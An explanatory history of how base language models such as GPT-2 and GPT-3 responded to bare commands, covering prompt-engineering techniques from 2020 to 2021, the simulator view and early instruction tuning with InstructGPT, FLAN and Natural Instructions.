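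That conclusion is too strong, because GPT-2 also repeated itself when there were no instructions to understand. In *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration*, Holtzman, Buys and colleagues (2019) had a smaller GPT-2 model continue the openings of ordinary web pages. With greedy decoding, the method also used for the word and character tasks, 73.66% of the continuations ended in a loop, compared with 0.36% with nucleus sampling. They also found that each repetition of a phrase made another more probable. The two papers count repetition differently, so their percentages aren't directly comparable, but greedy decoding is a plausible alternative explanation for the repetition. Larger models can have the same problem. *Improving Open-Ended Text Generation via Adaptive Decoding* (2024) reports significant repetition from the GPT-3 base model under greedy decoding.

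The form of the repetitions fits document continuation rather well. Efrat and Levy examined 50 repetitive outputs from each task. On the word task, all 50 repeated both the sentence and some version of the instructions. On the character task, 96% began with the sentence, and 54% repeated nothing else. Efrat and Levy concluded that GPT-2 was overly sensitive to small changes in the instructions. One such change was that the word prompt ended with a full stop and the character prompt with a colon. Another command is a natural next line after a complete command, while a colon usually introduces the text the command refers to. Nobody seems to have tested this explanation, but it would account for much of the difference.

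Still, repetition can't fully explain the low accuracy. Sampling, which usually prevents loops, did even worse on both tasks. Excluding every repetitive output raises GPT-2's accuracy only to about 3.7% for words and 3.2% for characters, below the scores for always answering "the" or "e".

### Where GPT-2 probably lacked the ability

The character task is the one GPT-2 most likely failed simply because it could not do it. GPT-2 may receive a common word as a single token, which does not show the word's spelling. *Instruction Induction* (Honovich, Shaham and colleagues, 2022), which Levy co-authored, tested the much larger GPT-3 on letters. The prompt contained five worked examples and no instruction. The examples made it fairly obvious that an answer should come next and what kind.

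GPT-3 got the first letter of a word right 97% of the time and spelled out whole words correctly 98% of the time, but it got the second letter right only 25% of the time. Evidently it had learned the spellings but couldn't pick out a letter by its position in one step. GPT-2 had less than a hundredth as many parameters and had to find letters as far as the 40th character of a sentence, so it would almost certainly have failed however clear the request was.

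Training a model to follow instructions doesn't remove this weakness. In *CharBench*, Uzan and Pinter (2025) asked chat models for the position of a given letter in a word of four to ten letters. GPT-4o, the best of the seven models they tested, was right 63% to 65% of the time. Models tended to do worse when the letter was inside a longer token, as one would expect if tokens hide the positions of letters.

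The evidence from the noun task is mixed. GPT-2's nine complete lists came mostly from short sentences, and adding a condition cut its accuracy by more than half. Both suggest that difficulty mattered. But the condition also raised the share of repetitive outputs from 10% to 30%, so some of the drop may have come from GPT-2 continuing the prompt instead of carrying it out. The word task is even harder to judge. Words correspond to tokens much better than letters do, but GPT-2 had to count up to 20 words, and the prompt had no worked examples to make the request clear.

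Wording also contributed to the low scores. In *Reframing Instructional Prompts to GPTk's Language* (2021), Mishra, Khashabi and colleagues cited the Turking Test and asked whether such failures came from hard tasks or from complex phrasing. They rewrote crowd-work instructions as concrete requests, lists or series of simpler tasks. The rewrites raised the average score of GPT-2 models by 6.7 points when the prompt included five worked examples. Some rewrites also made the task easier, so phrasing doesn't explain the whole gain.

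### Two conjectures

Efrat and Levy suggested that a larger model, or one trained on instructional language, might do better. They also raised the possibility that models can't learn to follow instructions from text alone and would need grounding, a link between words and the world outside language.

The second idea comes from *Climbing towards NLU* (Bender and Koller, 2020), which defines meaning as the relation between a piece of language and what its speaker intends to communicate. In the paper's thought experiment, an octopus taps an undersea cable between two stranded people and learns to predict their messages. It then cuts the cable and poses as one of them. It can manage small talk, but when the other person asks how to fight off a bear with some sticks, it can't help because it has never connected the words "bear" or "stick" with real bears or sticks.

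Bender and Koller gave GPT-2 a similar plea, and it produced "You're not going to get away with this!" The output gives no useful advice, but it is a plausible next line in a thriller, so it fits their theory and document continuation equally well. They also tried a longer prompt with explicit cues. The results were no more helpful, which is somewhat better evidence that GPT-2 lacked the ability to give useful advice.

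Later models support the first conjecture, and training seems to have mattered more than size. In *Cross-Task Generalization*, Mishra and colleagues trained BART, a model with 140 million parameters, on 49 crowd-work tasks with their instructions. On 12 unseen tasks, it scored 32 on ROUGE-L, against 13 for a version trained without instructions and 24 for the far larger davinci-instruct. Models trained separately on each task still did much better, averaging 66, and people answered with more than 96% accuracy. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) reports that human raters preferred the outputs of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters, slightly fewer than GPT-2 had, to those of the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3.

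These models had no cameras or bodies, yet they learned to follow instructions better. If grounding means contact with the physical world, this is strong evidence against the second conjecture. Bender and Koller's own argument covers only models trained only to predict text. They exempt models trained on reading-comprehension data because such data specify how one text relates to another. They also list dialogues labelled for success as a possible source of grounding, and human ratings of a model's answers are similar. If ratings and pairs of instructions and answers count as grounding, the two conjectures are largely the same.

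## What GPT-3 wrote when given a bare command

Efrat and Levy did not test GPT-3, and most of the evidence on how it handled bare commands consists of individual outputs. OpenAI published the best-known ones in January 2022, in its announcement of InstructGPT and in the paper describing the model, *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*. Both show GPT-3's outputs next to InstructGPT's to illustrate the improvement.

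### Commands followed by commands

When given the prompt "Explain the moon landing to a 6 year old in a few sentences", GPT-3 wrote four more commands to explain something to a 6 year old: gravity, relativity, the big bang and evolution. Only the relativity command kept the phrase "in a few sentences". All five lines could come from a teacher's list of practice topics or a blogger's list of challenges for science writers, and a real list of either kind wouldn't contain the explanations. The moon landing is a historical event and the other four topics are scientific theories, so the theme seems to be things that are hard to explain to a child, not space travel.

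The second example is a command in French to write a short story about a frog that travels through time to ancient Greece. GPT-3 responded with three more commands in French, each beginning "Écrivez une histoire" ("Write a story"). In one, a child who wants to know all about the games of the gods ends up inside one of their stories. In the others, a young man has an adventure in a distant era, and a child has an imaginary friend who lets him travel through time. All four commands could appear in a list of creative-writing prompts for a French class. GPT-3 kept the language, genre and theme of the original, so poor French can't explain why it didn't write the story.

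The paper's appendix has the same command in Swedish. GPT-3 continued it with another command, to write a few lines about how "he" settles into life there (presumably the frog in Greece). The next lines were questions about the reader's regrets, future wife and preferred name. The first line would fit the second part of a school assignment, and the rest would fit a list of diary topics.

### Questions followed by questions, or by an answer

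The paper's other three well-known examples are questions rather than commands. One is "What is the purpose of the list C in the code below?", followed by a short Python function that computes binomial coefficients (the number of ways to choose some items from a larger set). GPT-3 continued with four options, labelled A to D: to store the value of C[0], C[1], C[i] or C[i − 1]. All of this could appear in a programming exam, with the answer key on another page. None of the options is a good answer, because the list holds a whole row of values that the function keeps updating.

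GPT-3 also produced a multiple-choice question in one of 157 tests from August 2020, which the psychologist Gary Marcus and the computer scientist Ernest Davis published in *Experiments testing GPT-3's ability at commonsense reasoning*. The prompt was an unfinished sentence about what toy soldiers will probably do if someone breaks the glass bottle that holds them. GPT-3 listed "be angry", "be sad", "be happy" and "be scared", then repeated the sentence and completed it with "be angry". Marcus and Davis pointed out that nothing in their prompt had called for multiple choice.

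The next question in the InstructGPT paper is "Why is it important to eat socks after meditating?" GPT-3 followed it with another question, "What can you learn from socks?", and answered that one instead, connecting the taste of socks with enlightenment. It then wrote a question and answer about the true flavor of the awakened mind, which it gave as that of smelly feet. All of this could appear on a humorous question-and-answer page about meditation. The researchers had chosen the question for its false premise, and a joke is a sensible prediction of what follows such a question on the web. InstructGPT did answer the question, but its output is arguably more misleading, because it accepted the premise and attributed theories about the benefits of eating socks to unnamed experts.

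The last of the five examples doesn't fit the pattern, because GPT-3 answered the question immediately, though incorrectly. When asked what would happen if someone shot a cannonball straight at a pumpkin, it wrote that the pumpkin would pull the cannonball in and the cannonball would bounce off, because a pumpkin is a strong magnet. The researchers thought the pumpkin would probably explode. A question-and-answer site with a confused or joking contributor could contain both the question and GPT-3's answer, so it isn't clear that GPT-3 lacked the knowledge to answer correctly.

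The appendix contains one more question, "How can I steal from a grocery store without getting caught?" GPT-3 wrote a closing quotation mark and then four more questions in quotation marks, including how to get away with murder and how to win back an ex-girlfriend. Such a list could appear in an article about what people type into search engines. The output isn't a refusal, though a user might mistake it for one because it contains no advice on stealing.

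### How the researchers chose the examples

The researchers chose the French, code, socks and cannonball prompts to illustrate particular behaviors, but they did not choose among the outputs. They also gave GPT-3 no introductory text to steer it toward following instructions, so they warned that the socks and cannonball outputs don't fully reflect its ability to answer questions. OpenAI did not explain in its announcement how it chose the moon-landing example.

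GPT-3 answered the code question about 50% of the time, according to the InstructGPT paper, so it did not always treat the question as part of an exam, as the four options alone might suggest. That rate is higher than one would expect from the paper's general statement that GPT-3 "rarely follows instructions" about code or in languages other than English. The researchers did not systematically measure how often it follows such instructions.

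Choosing which prompts to publish can amount to choosing outputs. Suppose researchers try twenty commands once each, and each has a 10% chance of producing a list of further commands. The chance of at least one list is 88%. If they publish that case, readers will overestimate how often lists occur, even though the researchers chose only the prompt. Generating a new output after choosing the prompt would avoid most of this problem. The paper's captions don't make clear whether its researchers did this.

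Five other examples in the appendix are probably more representative. Contractors wrote their prompts for InstructGPT's training data, and the researchers selected these five out of fifteen to show a range of tasks, but again did not choose among the outputs.

| Prompt | What GPT-3 wrote | Possible document |
|---|---|---|
| List one good and one bad trend from a news passage on jobs | Three more paragraphs of news | News article |
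| Use "serendipity" in a sentence, after a definition of it | New definitions, each followed by the same command | Vocabulary worksheet |
| Make a shopping list from a recipe | The baking time and temperature | Recipe |
| Answer three questions printed below a news article | Three numbered answers | Reading test with answers |
| Explain the "anxiety lump" people feel in the chest | A long explanation | Question-and-answer page |

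GPT-3 attempted two of the five tasks. With so few cases, the standard 95% interval for the true rate runs from about 5% to 85%. For the jobs passage and the recipe, the command came first and a block of text followed, so each prompt ended in the middle of an article or a recipe, which GPT-3 continued. In the reading test, the questions came last, and GPT-3 answered them. It got the first one wrong, saying Chief Justice John Roberts had announced Ruth Bader Ginsburg's death when, according to the article, the Supreme Court had.

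The recipe in the prompt stopped just before the dish went into the oven, so the baking instructions were the natural next step. InstructGPT began with almost the same baking instructions, then listed the ingredients. Its extra training had evidently not removed the tendency to continue the recipe.

The serendipity output looks less like a worksheet. A real worksheet would probably move on to another word, but GPT-3 defined "serendipity" three more times, once as the ability to see something good in something bad. A tendency to repeat text explains this output about as well as the idea that GPT-3 was continuing a worksheet.

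The appendix also has a request to describe some code that ends with the label "Description:", and GPT-3 did describe the code. OpenAI's other examples, excluding the reading test, include six imperatives, counting the moon landing, and five questions. GPT-3 carried out none of the imperatives and answered two of the questions. This fits what web formats suggest, that a question is more likely than an imperative to get an answer, though eleven hand-picked prompts can't establish it.

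### Forum replies and unrelated text

GPT-3's explanation of the anxiety lump is the closest thing to a forum reply in the paper. The prompt began with "ELI5", the label for questions on Reddit's ExplainLikeImFive forum. GPT-3 began with "ANSWER:" and a promise to give a full answer "without jumping too far into the weeds", as a forum member might. A paragraph later, it called the text an article, followed by headings and a list of causes like those on a health website. The output therefore seems to change from a forum reply to a health article.

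There seems to be no published GPT-3 output that clearly shows the model continuing a bare command as a forum thread. Such a continuation is plausible, but accounts of it are general descriptions that don't quote actual outputs. The record may be thin partly because people rarely sent GPT-3 bare commands. Customers seldom submitted instruction-like prompts to the ordinary GPT-3 models, which is one reason the InstructGPT researchers had contractors write prompts.

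In *The model `text-ada-001` has been deprecated*, a thread on OpenAI's community forum, a user reports asking an unnamed completion model what InstructGPT models were for and how they differed from ordinary completion models. The model answered that InstructGPT could carry out a list of instructions, such as taking a picture of the Eiffel Tower. It then wrote a follow-up question, answered it, and started to repeat both. The user thought the model was treating the question as part of a longer document and began to loop once the pattern of the earlier text became dominant. This is only supporting evidence, since the model may not have been GPT-3 itself.

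The clearest examples of unrelated text come from Marcus and Davis, although their prompts were mostly story openings, not commands. In one, the narrator stirs lemonade with a cigarette, which turns out to be a bad idea. GPT-3 wrote that the cigarette kept falling on the floor, closed a quotation mark, and continued: "That's when he decided to start the Cremation Association of North America". They called this "irrelevant nonsense". It is nonsense as an answer to their question about lemonade, but the quotation mark suggests a company profile in which the founder has just finished an anecdote.

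In another test, the prompt described someone trying to drink cold tomato soup through a napkin. GPT-3 finished the sentence, added "What do you do?", and continued with similar questions about a car door that wouldn't open and clothes stolen from a laundry room. Marcus and Davis described this as "random blathering", but the questions would be quite normal in a list of conversation topics for a language class.

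Marcus and Davis counted 71 successes, 70 failures and 16 flawed outputs, but called these numbers "essentially meaningless". They had designed the prompts to be difficult and had dropped those that AI Dungeon, a text game running on a version of GPT-3, handled well.

### What one output can show

A single output proves that the model can produce that continuation. If the researchers did not choose it from several outputs, it is also evidence that similar continuations are not extremely rare for that prompt. By the usual statistical standard, getting a list of commands on the first attempt is consistent with GPT-3 writing such lists anywhere from 5% to 100% of the time. Estimating a rate near 50% to within ten percentage points would take about a hundred outputs.

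A single failed output proves only that the prompt didn't work, not that GPT-3 was unable to do the task. The blog post *GPT-3: Using Fiction to Demonstrate How Prompts Impact Output Quality* (2020) made this point soon after GPT-3's release. It compared four slightly different prompts for the opening of a story, running each five times, to show how much the wording could affect quality.

Marcus and Davis ran most of their prompts at two settings, and their results illustrate the problem. In one prompt, a child's mother was in Barcelona and the father was in Tokyo at the time of the birth. At one setting, GPT-3 wrote that the child was born in Barcelona, and at the other, in Tokyo. Someone who saw only one output could have reported that GPT-3 could infer a child's birthplace from the mother's location, or that it couldn't, depending on which output they saw.

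The main difference between the two settings was the temperature, a number $T$ that changes how strongly sampling favors probable tokens. If $p_i$ is the model's probability for token $i$, the software samples from

$$q_i = \frac{p_i^{1/T}}{\sum_j p_j^{1/T}}$$

Sampling at a temperature of 1 uses the model's probabilities unchanged. As the temperature approaches 0, sampling becomes greedy decoding. The InstructGPT researchers used 0.7 for the GPT-3 outputs in their appendix because GPT-3 performed poorly at high temperatures. At 0.7, an 80/20 choice between two tokens becomes 88/12. Even a thousand outputs at this setting would underrepresent some less likely continuations the model learned in pretraining.

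### How the moon landing became the standard example

OpenAI placed the moon-landing command near the top of its announcement, followed by GPT-3's list and InstructGPT's one-sentence explanation. The Decoder, a technology news site, reprinted the command and both outputs. Jan Leike used the example in interviews with two other outlets on the day of the announcement.

According to Axios, Leike said that GPT-3 "might explain the theories of gravity, relativity and the Big Bang", but GPT-3 only wrote commands to explain them. Kahn's (2022) Fortune article, *OpenAI says its making progress on “The Alignment Problem”*, correctly reported that GPT-3 might begin writing "similar phrases". The difference matters because a model that explains gravity has treated the command as a request and got the topic wrong, whereas GPT-3 continued a list of commands.

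Leike's explanation, that GPT-3 was guessing how the text would continue on "a random webpage", fits the output well. He contrasted predicting the next word with "safely and effectively doing a task the user wants to perform". The example shows this contrast clearly because the task is so simple that GPT-3 is unlikely to have failed for lack of ability, and readers can recognize the list without knowing French or Python. The cannonball question would have been a poor example because GPT-3 answered it, and the code question would have needed a note about the other half of the outputs.

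InstructGPT's good answer to the moon-landing command may be less impressive than it looks. *A kinder gentler language model*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, gives that command as an example of the prompts that contractors wrote for InstructGPT's training. If InstructGPT was trained on the command, its answer is little evidence of how it would handle a new one, though GPT-3's output is just as informative either way.

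Andrej Karpathy, then a researcher at OpenAI, gave a more general version of Leike's explanation in *State of GPT*, a talk at a Microsoft conference in May 2023. He wrote on a slide that a base model "does not answer questions" and "only wants to complete internet documents" (Karpathy, 2023). The first statement is too strong, as the cannonball and code questions show, and "wants" is a metaphor for what the model is likely to write. He wrote more carefully on the same slide that a base model often responds to questions with more questions.

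Karpathy gave the example of a command to write a poem about bread and cheese. He explained that a base model may continue the command with more requests, but that a prompt beginning "Here is a poem about bread and cheese" is more likely to produce the poem. On web pages, a poem usually follows a line like that.

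## How GPT-3's users got answers, 2020 to 2021

Karpathy's tip to begin with "Here is a poem about bread and cheese" used a technique that was almost three years old. OpenAI opened GPT-3 to selected outside users in June 2020. These users soon found that bare commands worked poorly and that it was better to write the beginning of a document in which the text they wanted would come next. People called this prompt programming, and later prompt engineering. In *Prompt Programming for Large Language Models*, Reynolds and McDonell (2021) noted that it had spread mostly through blogs and social media. Their rule was to look for prompts that a human writer would complete by doing the task.

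### One task, three prompts

Suppose a user gives GPT-3 only the command "Summarize this for a second-grade student:", followed by a passage. The words "second-grade student" suggest teaching material, where the summary could be an exercise for someone else to do. The prompt also ends with the passage, so another paragraph of the passage is a natural continuation. GPT-3 had continued a news article and a recipe for the same reason.

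Many users wrote a short story instead of a command. It starts with "My second grader asked me what this passage means", followed by the passage, then "I rephrased it for him in plain terms that a second grader could understand" and a colon. This prompt contains no request, but it gives much more information about the document than a command does. The passage is over, a parent has already written the simple version, and that version begins right after the colon.

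A few-shot prompt uses examples instead of a command or a story. The user writes several passages, each followed by "In simple words:" and a summary, and ends with the new passage and the same label. The examples show the length and vocabulary of a good summary more precisely than a description could. But GPT-3 could process only 2,048 tokens at once, or roughly 1,500 words. If each passage has 200 words and each summary 50, five examples leave just enough room for the new passage and its summary. GPT-3 might also copy the examples' subject matter along with their format.

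In one of GPT-3's tests, the model had to work out which noun a pronoun referred to. Brown and colleagues gave the prompt the heading "Final Exam with Answer Key", followed by instructions, a passage, a question and "Answer:". On an ordinary exam sheet, another question would probably come next, but the words "with Answer Key" make that much less likely.

The opening can also affect how well the model writes. The four story prompts in the blog post *GPT-3* differed only in the line above the title and author. Stories introduced as "award winning" had more polished sentences, while those introduced as coming from fanfiction.net had more spelling and grammar mistakes. This difference would be expected if the model predicts the writer's skill along with the story. The evidence is weak, since the blogger judged only five stories per prompt and knew which prompt had produced each. Even with a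 title and an author in the prompt, 4 of 24 attempts produced something other than a story, such as a copyright notice.

Reynolds and McDonell credit the writer Gwern Branwen with the most comprehensive survey of GPT-3's abilities. Branwen advised users to imagine that somebody had already written the text they wanted, and to supply its title, introduction or first few sentences. When he tried to get literary parodies, GPT-3 kept drifting into one-line reviews of famous novels or into fan fiction. After he wrote the first two or three sentences of a parody himself, GPT-3 finished it and produced dozens more, each with the original passage next to it. He also suggested imagining the prompt as an email from a stranger, because a prompt was probably too ambiguous for GPT-3 if the recipient couldn't tell whether it was a joke, spam or a request.

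### French to English

Reynolds and McDonell had little money or time for experiments, so they measured only one task, translation from French to English. They used two smaller versions of GPT-3, Babbage and Curie, and compared three prompt formats. One came from the GPT-3 paper. Another had only "French:", the sentence to translate, and "English:" on a new line. The third presented a "masterful French translator" who "flawlessly translates the phrase into English". The scores are in BLEU, as for GPT-2's translations.

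| Format | Examples | Babbage | Curie |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 paper | 0 | 15.9 | 18.7 |
| GPT-3 paper | 1 | 21.8 | 24.1 |
| GPT-3 paper | 10 | 25.1 | 27.9 |
| Labels with colons | 0 | 23.5 | 33.3 |
| Labels with colons | 1 | 18.0 | 27.6 |
| Labels with colons | 10 | 24.1 | 33.4 |
| Masterful translator | 0 | 26.5 | 32.9 |

A prompt with two labels and no examples scored 5.4 points higher than ten examples in the GPT-3 paper's format on Curie, but 1.6 points lower on Babbage. The masterful translator prompt, also without examples, scored higher than those ten examples on both models, by 5 points on Curie and 1.4 on Babbage.

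OpenAI had reported a higher score than any of these, 38.3, with 64 examples and a model that was probably the same size as Curie. Reynolds and McDonell couldn't run 64 examples. Their attempts to reproduce OpenAI's other results mostly scored lower, by more than 7 points when Curie was given one example. They suspected the cause was changes to OpenAI's service or settings they didn't know about. Their results are therefore good evidence that format matters a great deal, but much weaker evidence that examples are unnecessary.

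Adding one example to the colon format lowered the score by more than 5 points on both models. Reynolds and McDonell read the outputs and concluded that GPT-3 was treating the example and the new sentence as parts of one narrative, so that meaning from the first carried over into the translation of the second. A French sentence, its translation and another French sentence can reasonably be read that way. Ten examples brought the scores back up, perhaps because ten unrelated sentences are hard to read as one narrative. But Reynolds and McDonell didn't count how many outputs contained meaning carried over from the example, so their explanation is plausible but still needs testing.

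They also noticed that when the GPT-3 paper's format failed without examples, GPT-3 often hadn't attempted a translation. It wrote another French sentence, or a row of blanks or underscores, as if a student was supposed to fill in the answer. If these outputs scored zero and the real attempts were as good as those with the colon format, about 44% of Curie's outputs would have been non-attempts. This figure is rough because BLEU isn't a simple average over sentences, but it suggests how much of a low score could come from continuing the wrong document.

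For this reason, Reynolds and McDonell wanted researchers to report scores both with and without the non-attempts. They predicted that excluding non-attempts would shrink or eliminate the gap between scores with no examples and scores with 64, but they didn't run that comparison. They also claimed more broadly that examples usually help a model locate a task it has already learned, much as in the theory of Xie and colleagues. This is hard to dispute for translation, since ten sentence pairs are too few to teach a model French. It is less convincing for unusual tasks or formats, and Reynolds and McDonell recommended examples for some of these.

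Practical advice from this period was to write prompts that ruled out unwanted continuations. If the prompt is "Translate French to English:" followed by a French sentence, the model most often fails by continuing in French. Starting a new line after the sentence makes a translation more likely. Changing the command to "Translate this French sentence to English" and putting the French sentence in quotation marks also help. The quoted passage could still have a second line, so it helps to add the label "English:" after it, where more French would be very strange.

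### When to blame the prompt

Branwen concluded from experience that sampling can prove the presence of knowledge but not its absence. When GPT-3 fails, the cause may be the prompt, the sampling settings, or the way tokens hide the spelling of words. His principle was a useful answer to people who tried one prompt and announced that language models would never do the task.

Blaming the prompt for GPT-3's failures has a weakness, because however many prompts fail, a defender of the model can suppose that the next one would have worked. Without some limit on how many prompts to try, no result could refute the claim that GPT-3 can do a task.

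The other half of the principle needs care too, because people who try many prompts will sometimes succeed by luck. If someone tries twenty prompts on three multiple-choice questions with four options each, and the model guesses at random every time, there is a 27% chance that at least one prompt gets all three right. A fair test would fix the number of prompts in advance, choose the best one on practice questions, and score it on new ones. Failure would then be evidence of inability, though not proof, and a wider range of prompts would make that evidence stronger.

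Reynolds and McDonell gave the largest GPT-3 model the function f(x) = x*x and asked for f(f(3)), adding "Let's solve this problem by splitting it into steps." GPT-3 wrote out some steps and arrived at 27, but the correct answer is 81. A better prompt might still have helped, but not by getting GPT-3 to start on the problem, because it had already done so.

The same sentence had a different effect after a multiple-choice question about analogies. GPT-3 listed four steps for solving such questions, as a study guide might, including what to do "if the answer is not clear", but never chose an option. The prompt does seem to have caused this failure. To remedy this, Reynolds and McDonell wrote the beginning of an analysis of each option and let GPT-3 fill in the rest.

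The model's probabilities can provide evidence even when its outputs are useless. Branwen tested GPT-3 on parity, which means deciding whether a string of digits contains an odd or an even number of ones. As he added worked examples, the probabilities of the two possible answers stayed almost equal. GPT-3 had evidently learned from the examples that the answer should be a 0 or a 1, but not how to work out which. This is about the strongest evidence prompting alone can give that a model lacks an ability, at least for one way of writing the problem.

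### A transcript with an assistant in it

A user with many different requests needs a prompt that reads like a document in which someone answers all of them. OpenAI wrote one that introduces a conversation with an AI assistant who is "helpful, creative, clever, and very friendly". A human says hello, and the assistant says it is an AI created by OpenAI and offers to help. The user's message follows, and the prompt ends with the label "AI:".

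This assistant was one of many characters that users could get from the same model by changing the prompt. Another prompt of the time introduced Marv, a chatbot that answers reluctantly and with sarcasm, and a third introduced an enlightened Buddha.

Reynolds and McDonell thought that a familiar situation worked better than a list of demands. If a user tells GPT-3 to be thorough and to point out every mistake, it may write a comic dialogue in which its character always says the user is wrong and grows more and more exasperated. A conversation between a teacher and a student already implies the right behavior. They gave no numbers, but the comic dialogue is plausible because a demand for constant correction resembles the setup of a comedy sketch.

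*A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (Askell, Bai and colleagues, 2021) used a much longer transcript. Its prompt contained the fourteen sample conversations that Marks and colleagues later discussed, 4,600 words in all, in which the assistant is always polite, helpful and accurate. Two of the researchers wrote it without much planning, before they had any tests to optimize it for. The prompt was too long for GPT-3, but Anthropic's own base models could read 8,192 tokens, and it probably filled about three quarters of that. The largest of these models had 52 billion parameters.

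After writing the assistant's answer, a base model goes on to write the human's next message, because that is part of the transcript too. Askell and colleagues had their software treat the label "Human:" as the end of the reply, which hid the invented message from the user.

To measure the prompt's effect, the researchers wrote about 200 comparisons, each with a request and two possible responses, and checked whether the model favored the better one. For a request $q$ and a response $a$, they calculated

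$$I(a, q) = \log \frac{P(a \mid q)}{P(a)}$$

which measures how much more probable the response becomes once the request is there. The prompt raised accuracy, and larger models did better with it. It helped even on comparisons about harm, although none of the fourteen conversations has the assistant refuse a harmful request. Apparently the models had generalized from a polite, careful character to how such a person would react to something dangerous. These comparisons only test which of two finished answers a model finds more likely, however, and not what it would write itself.

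Other tests did look at what the models wrote. Askell and colleagues had them continue 1,000 web passages, half of which were toxic, and scored the results with an automatic detector. Without the prompt, toxicity rose with model size. Adding the prompt reduced toxicity, and after toxic passages the reduction was greater for larger models. On two sets of programming problems, the prompt worsened the small models' results and improved those of the models with 13 and 52 billion parameters. The prompt's 4,600 words of unrelated conversation may interfere with a small model's output.

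The results with human judges are harder to interpret. Contractors talked to pairs of models and chose the better response, about 6,000 times in all. They preferred the model with the full prompt to one whose prompt contained a single conversation. Askell and colleagues also write that people significantly prefer prompted models, but their experiment did not include a model without a prompt, because it would have been very unlikely to stay in the format of a dialogue or to stop when it should. The experiment therefore can't show how much the prompt improved the answers.

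Askell and colleagues saw limits to the method. The assistant in a transcript may imply that it can book a flight, because a helpful person might well be able to. To be honest, the assistant would need accurate information about what the model can and can't do, which the fourteen conversations don't provide.

The prompt also took up space in every conversation, so they tried to build its effect into the model. They call this context distillation. It trains a new copy of the model to predict text without the prompt as the original would with it, by minimizing

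$$L(\theta) = D_{KL}\big(p_0(X \mid C) \,\|\, p_\theta(X)\big)$$

where $C$ is the prompt, $X$ is other text, $p_0$ is the original model, $p_\theta$ is the copy, and $D_{KL}$ measures how far apart the two sets of predictions are.

Ordinary training on a prompt doesn't have the same effect as giving the model that prompt. For example, a model with the numbers from 1 to 63 in its prompt predicts 64 next, while training on the list teaches the model that such lists are common but doesn't make it predict 64 at the start of a new document. Context distillation worked about as well as the prompt on many of the tests, although contractors slightly preferred the real prompt, choosing it 53% of the time.

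### A prompt as evidence

In 2022 some heavy users of GPT-3 began to describe it as a simulator. A weather simulation has a current state and a rule for what happens next. With a language model, the text so far is the state, and the model's probabilities for the next token are the rule. The friendly assistant and the parent with the second grader are inside the simulation, like a storm in a weather simulation.

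On this view, a prompt is evidence about the process that was producing the text, such as a teacher typing a worksheet or two strangers arguing on a forum. This is the same idea as the sum over document types, except that a "process" also includes what the writer knows, how carefully they work and what they are trying to do. Reynolds and McDonell had already made a similar point, writing that a model's output reflects all the ways that any person could continue the prompt, while a particular person would have only some of them in mind.

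If that is right, the model may give a wrong answer because it is writing a character who would get the question wrong. In one anecdote, a user received a poor answer, asked what a "supersmart" version of the AI would answer, and got a correct response. Reynolds and McDonell's results are a better test, because the "masterful translator" format describes the writer as skilled. This format scored 3 points more than plain labels on Babbage and 0.4 points less on Curie, a negligible difference.

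There are good objections to the word "simulator". It can suggest that the model contains a working copy of the author's mind, but the view doesn't depend on that claim or provide evidence for it. Prediction can also be harder than writing. Suppose a web page lists large numbers, each followed by the two primes that the author multiplied to get it. The author only had to multiply, but a model that predicts the primes perfectly would have to factor the number. Almost any text could be a simulation of something, so the view also risks the same problem as blaming the prompt. Endless repetition fits the view worst, because hardly anyone writes that way.

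It has still held up well as a guide to writing prompts. It helps users focus on who would have written a text and why, which they can change, rather than on how politely or firmly to phrase an order.

### How users adapted

OpenAI published two lists of made-up sample prompts with its description of InstructGPT, one imitating what customers sent to GPT-3 and the other imitating what they sent to early InstructGPT models. Because the samples are invented, they can't establish how common each style was, but they give a good picture of what GPT-3's users had learned.

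| Task | Sent to GPT-3 | Sent to InstructGPT |
|---|---|---|
| Explain a passage to a child | The story about the second grader | "Summarize this for a second-grade student:" |
| Think of ideas | "Baby name ideas for a boy:", then two names and "3." | "List five ideas for how to regain enthusiasm for my career" |
| Pull out information | A text, then "Keywords:" | "Extract all place names from the article below:" |
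| Rewrite | A sentence, then "Alternate phrasing:" and an opening quotation mark | "Rewrite the following text to be more light-hearted:" |
| Answer a question | A question after "Q:", then "A:" | "Who built the statue of liberty?" |

The GPT-3 user starts the answer or marks where it belongs in nearly every example, whereas the InstructGPT user only states the request. The opening quotation mark in the rephrasing prompt makes GPT-3 very likely to write the new phrasing next.

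The division isn't perfect, since the GPT-3 list includes "Name some rare gems", and the InstructGPT list includes an article followed by "Tl;dr:" and the conversation with the friendly assistant. But instruction-like prompts to GPT-3 were rare. Users had probably noticed that bare commands didn't work well, though some may just have copied the sample prompts that came with OpenAI's service.

The lists also complicate comparing the two models. A prompt written for InstructGPT puts GPT-3 at a disadvantage, so OpenAI tested both on prompts written for each model. It then tried adding a carefully chosen opening to GPT-3's prompts, which narrowed the gap between the models but didn't close it.

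Later base models had to be prompted the same way. Meta, which released its first Llama models in 2023, warned users that its base models were not fine-tuned for chat or answering questions. It advised them to write prompts so that "the expected answer is the natural continuation of the prompt". To get an explanation of relativity, a user could write "Simply put, the theory of relativity states that" and let the model finish the sentence.

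## Training models to comply, 2021 to 2022

GPT-3's users got answers by writing documents in which an answer would come next. In 2021 several groups of researchers tried to change the model so that a command alone would be enough. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, the InstructGPT paper, contrasts the pretraining objective, "predicting the next token on a webpage from the internet", with the objective "follow the user's instructions helpfully and safely", and calls the pretraining objective misaligned because the two differ.

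Researchers trained the models further on text in which a response always follows the command. In the sum over document types, this should give more weight to pages with an answer, until a bare command leaves little doubt that an answer comes next. This training needs thousands of commands with good responses. Academic researchers made them from existing datasets, while OpenAI paid people to write them.

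### Datasets rewritten as instructions

Researchers had built hundreds of datasets to train and test software on language tasks. Most of them pair an input with a correct output but contain no command.

Mishra and colleagues took their commands from existing guidelines for crowd workers, which they requested from the creators of nine datasets. Efrat and Levy had given GPT-2 such guidelines almost unchanged, but Mishra and colleagues first split them into single steps. One set of guidelines contained 19. They then sorted the text under fixed headings, including a one-sentence command, a longer definition, things to avoid, and good and bad examples. This took roughly 5 to 34 hours per task. The resulting dataset, Natural Instructions, has 61 tasks and 193,000 input-output pairs. Each prompt ends with the new input and the label "output:", the kind of cue that GPT-3's users relied on.

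In *Finetuned Language Models Are Zero-Shot Learners*, Wei, Bosma and colleagues (2021) wrote the commands themselves. For each of 62 datasets, they wrote ten templates, which are sentences with gaps for the data. Up to three of the ten reversed the task, for example by asking for a movie review instead of asking whether a review was positive. They called the method instruction tuning and used it to turn LaMDA-PT, a Google base model with 137 billion parameters, into a model called FLAN.

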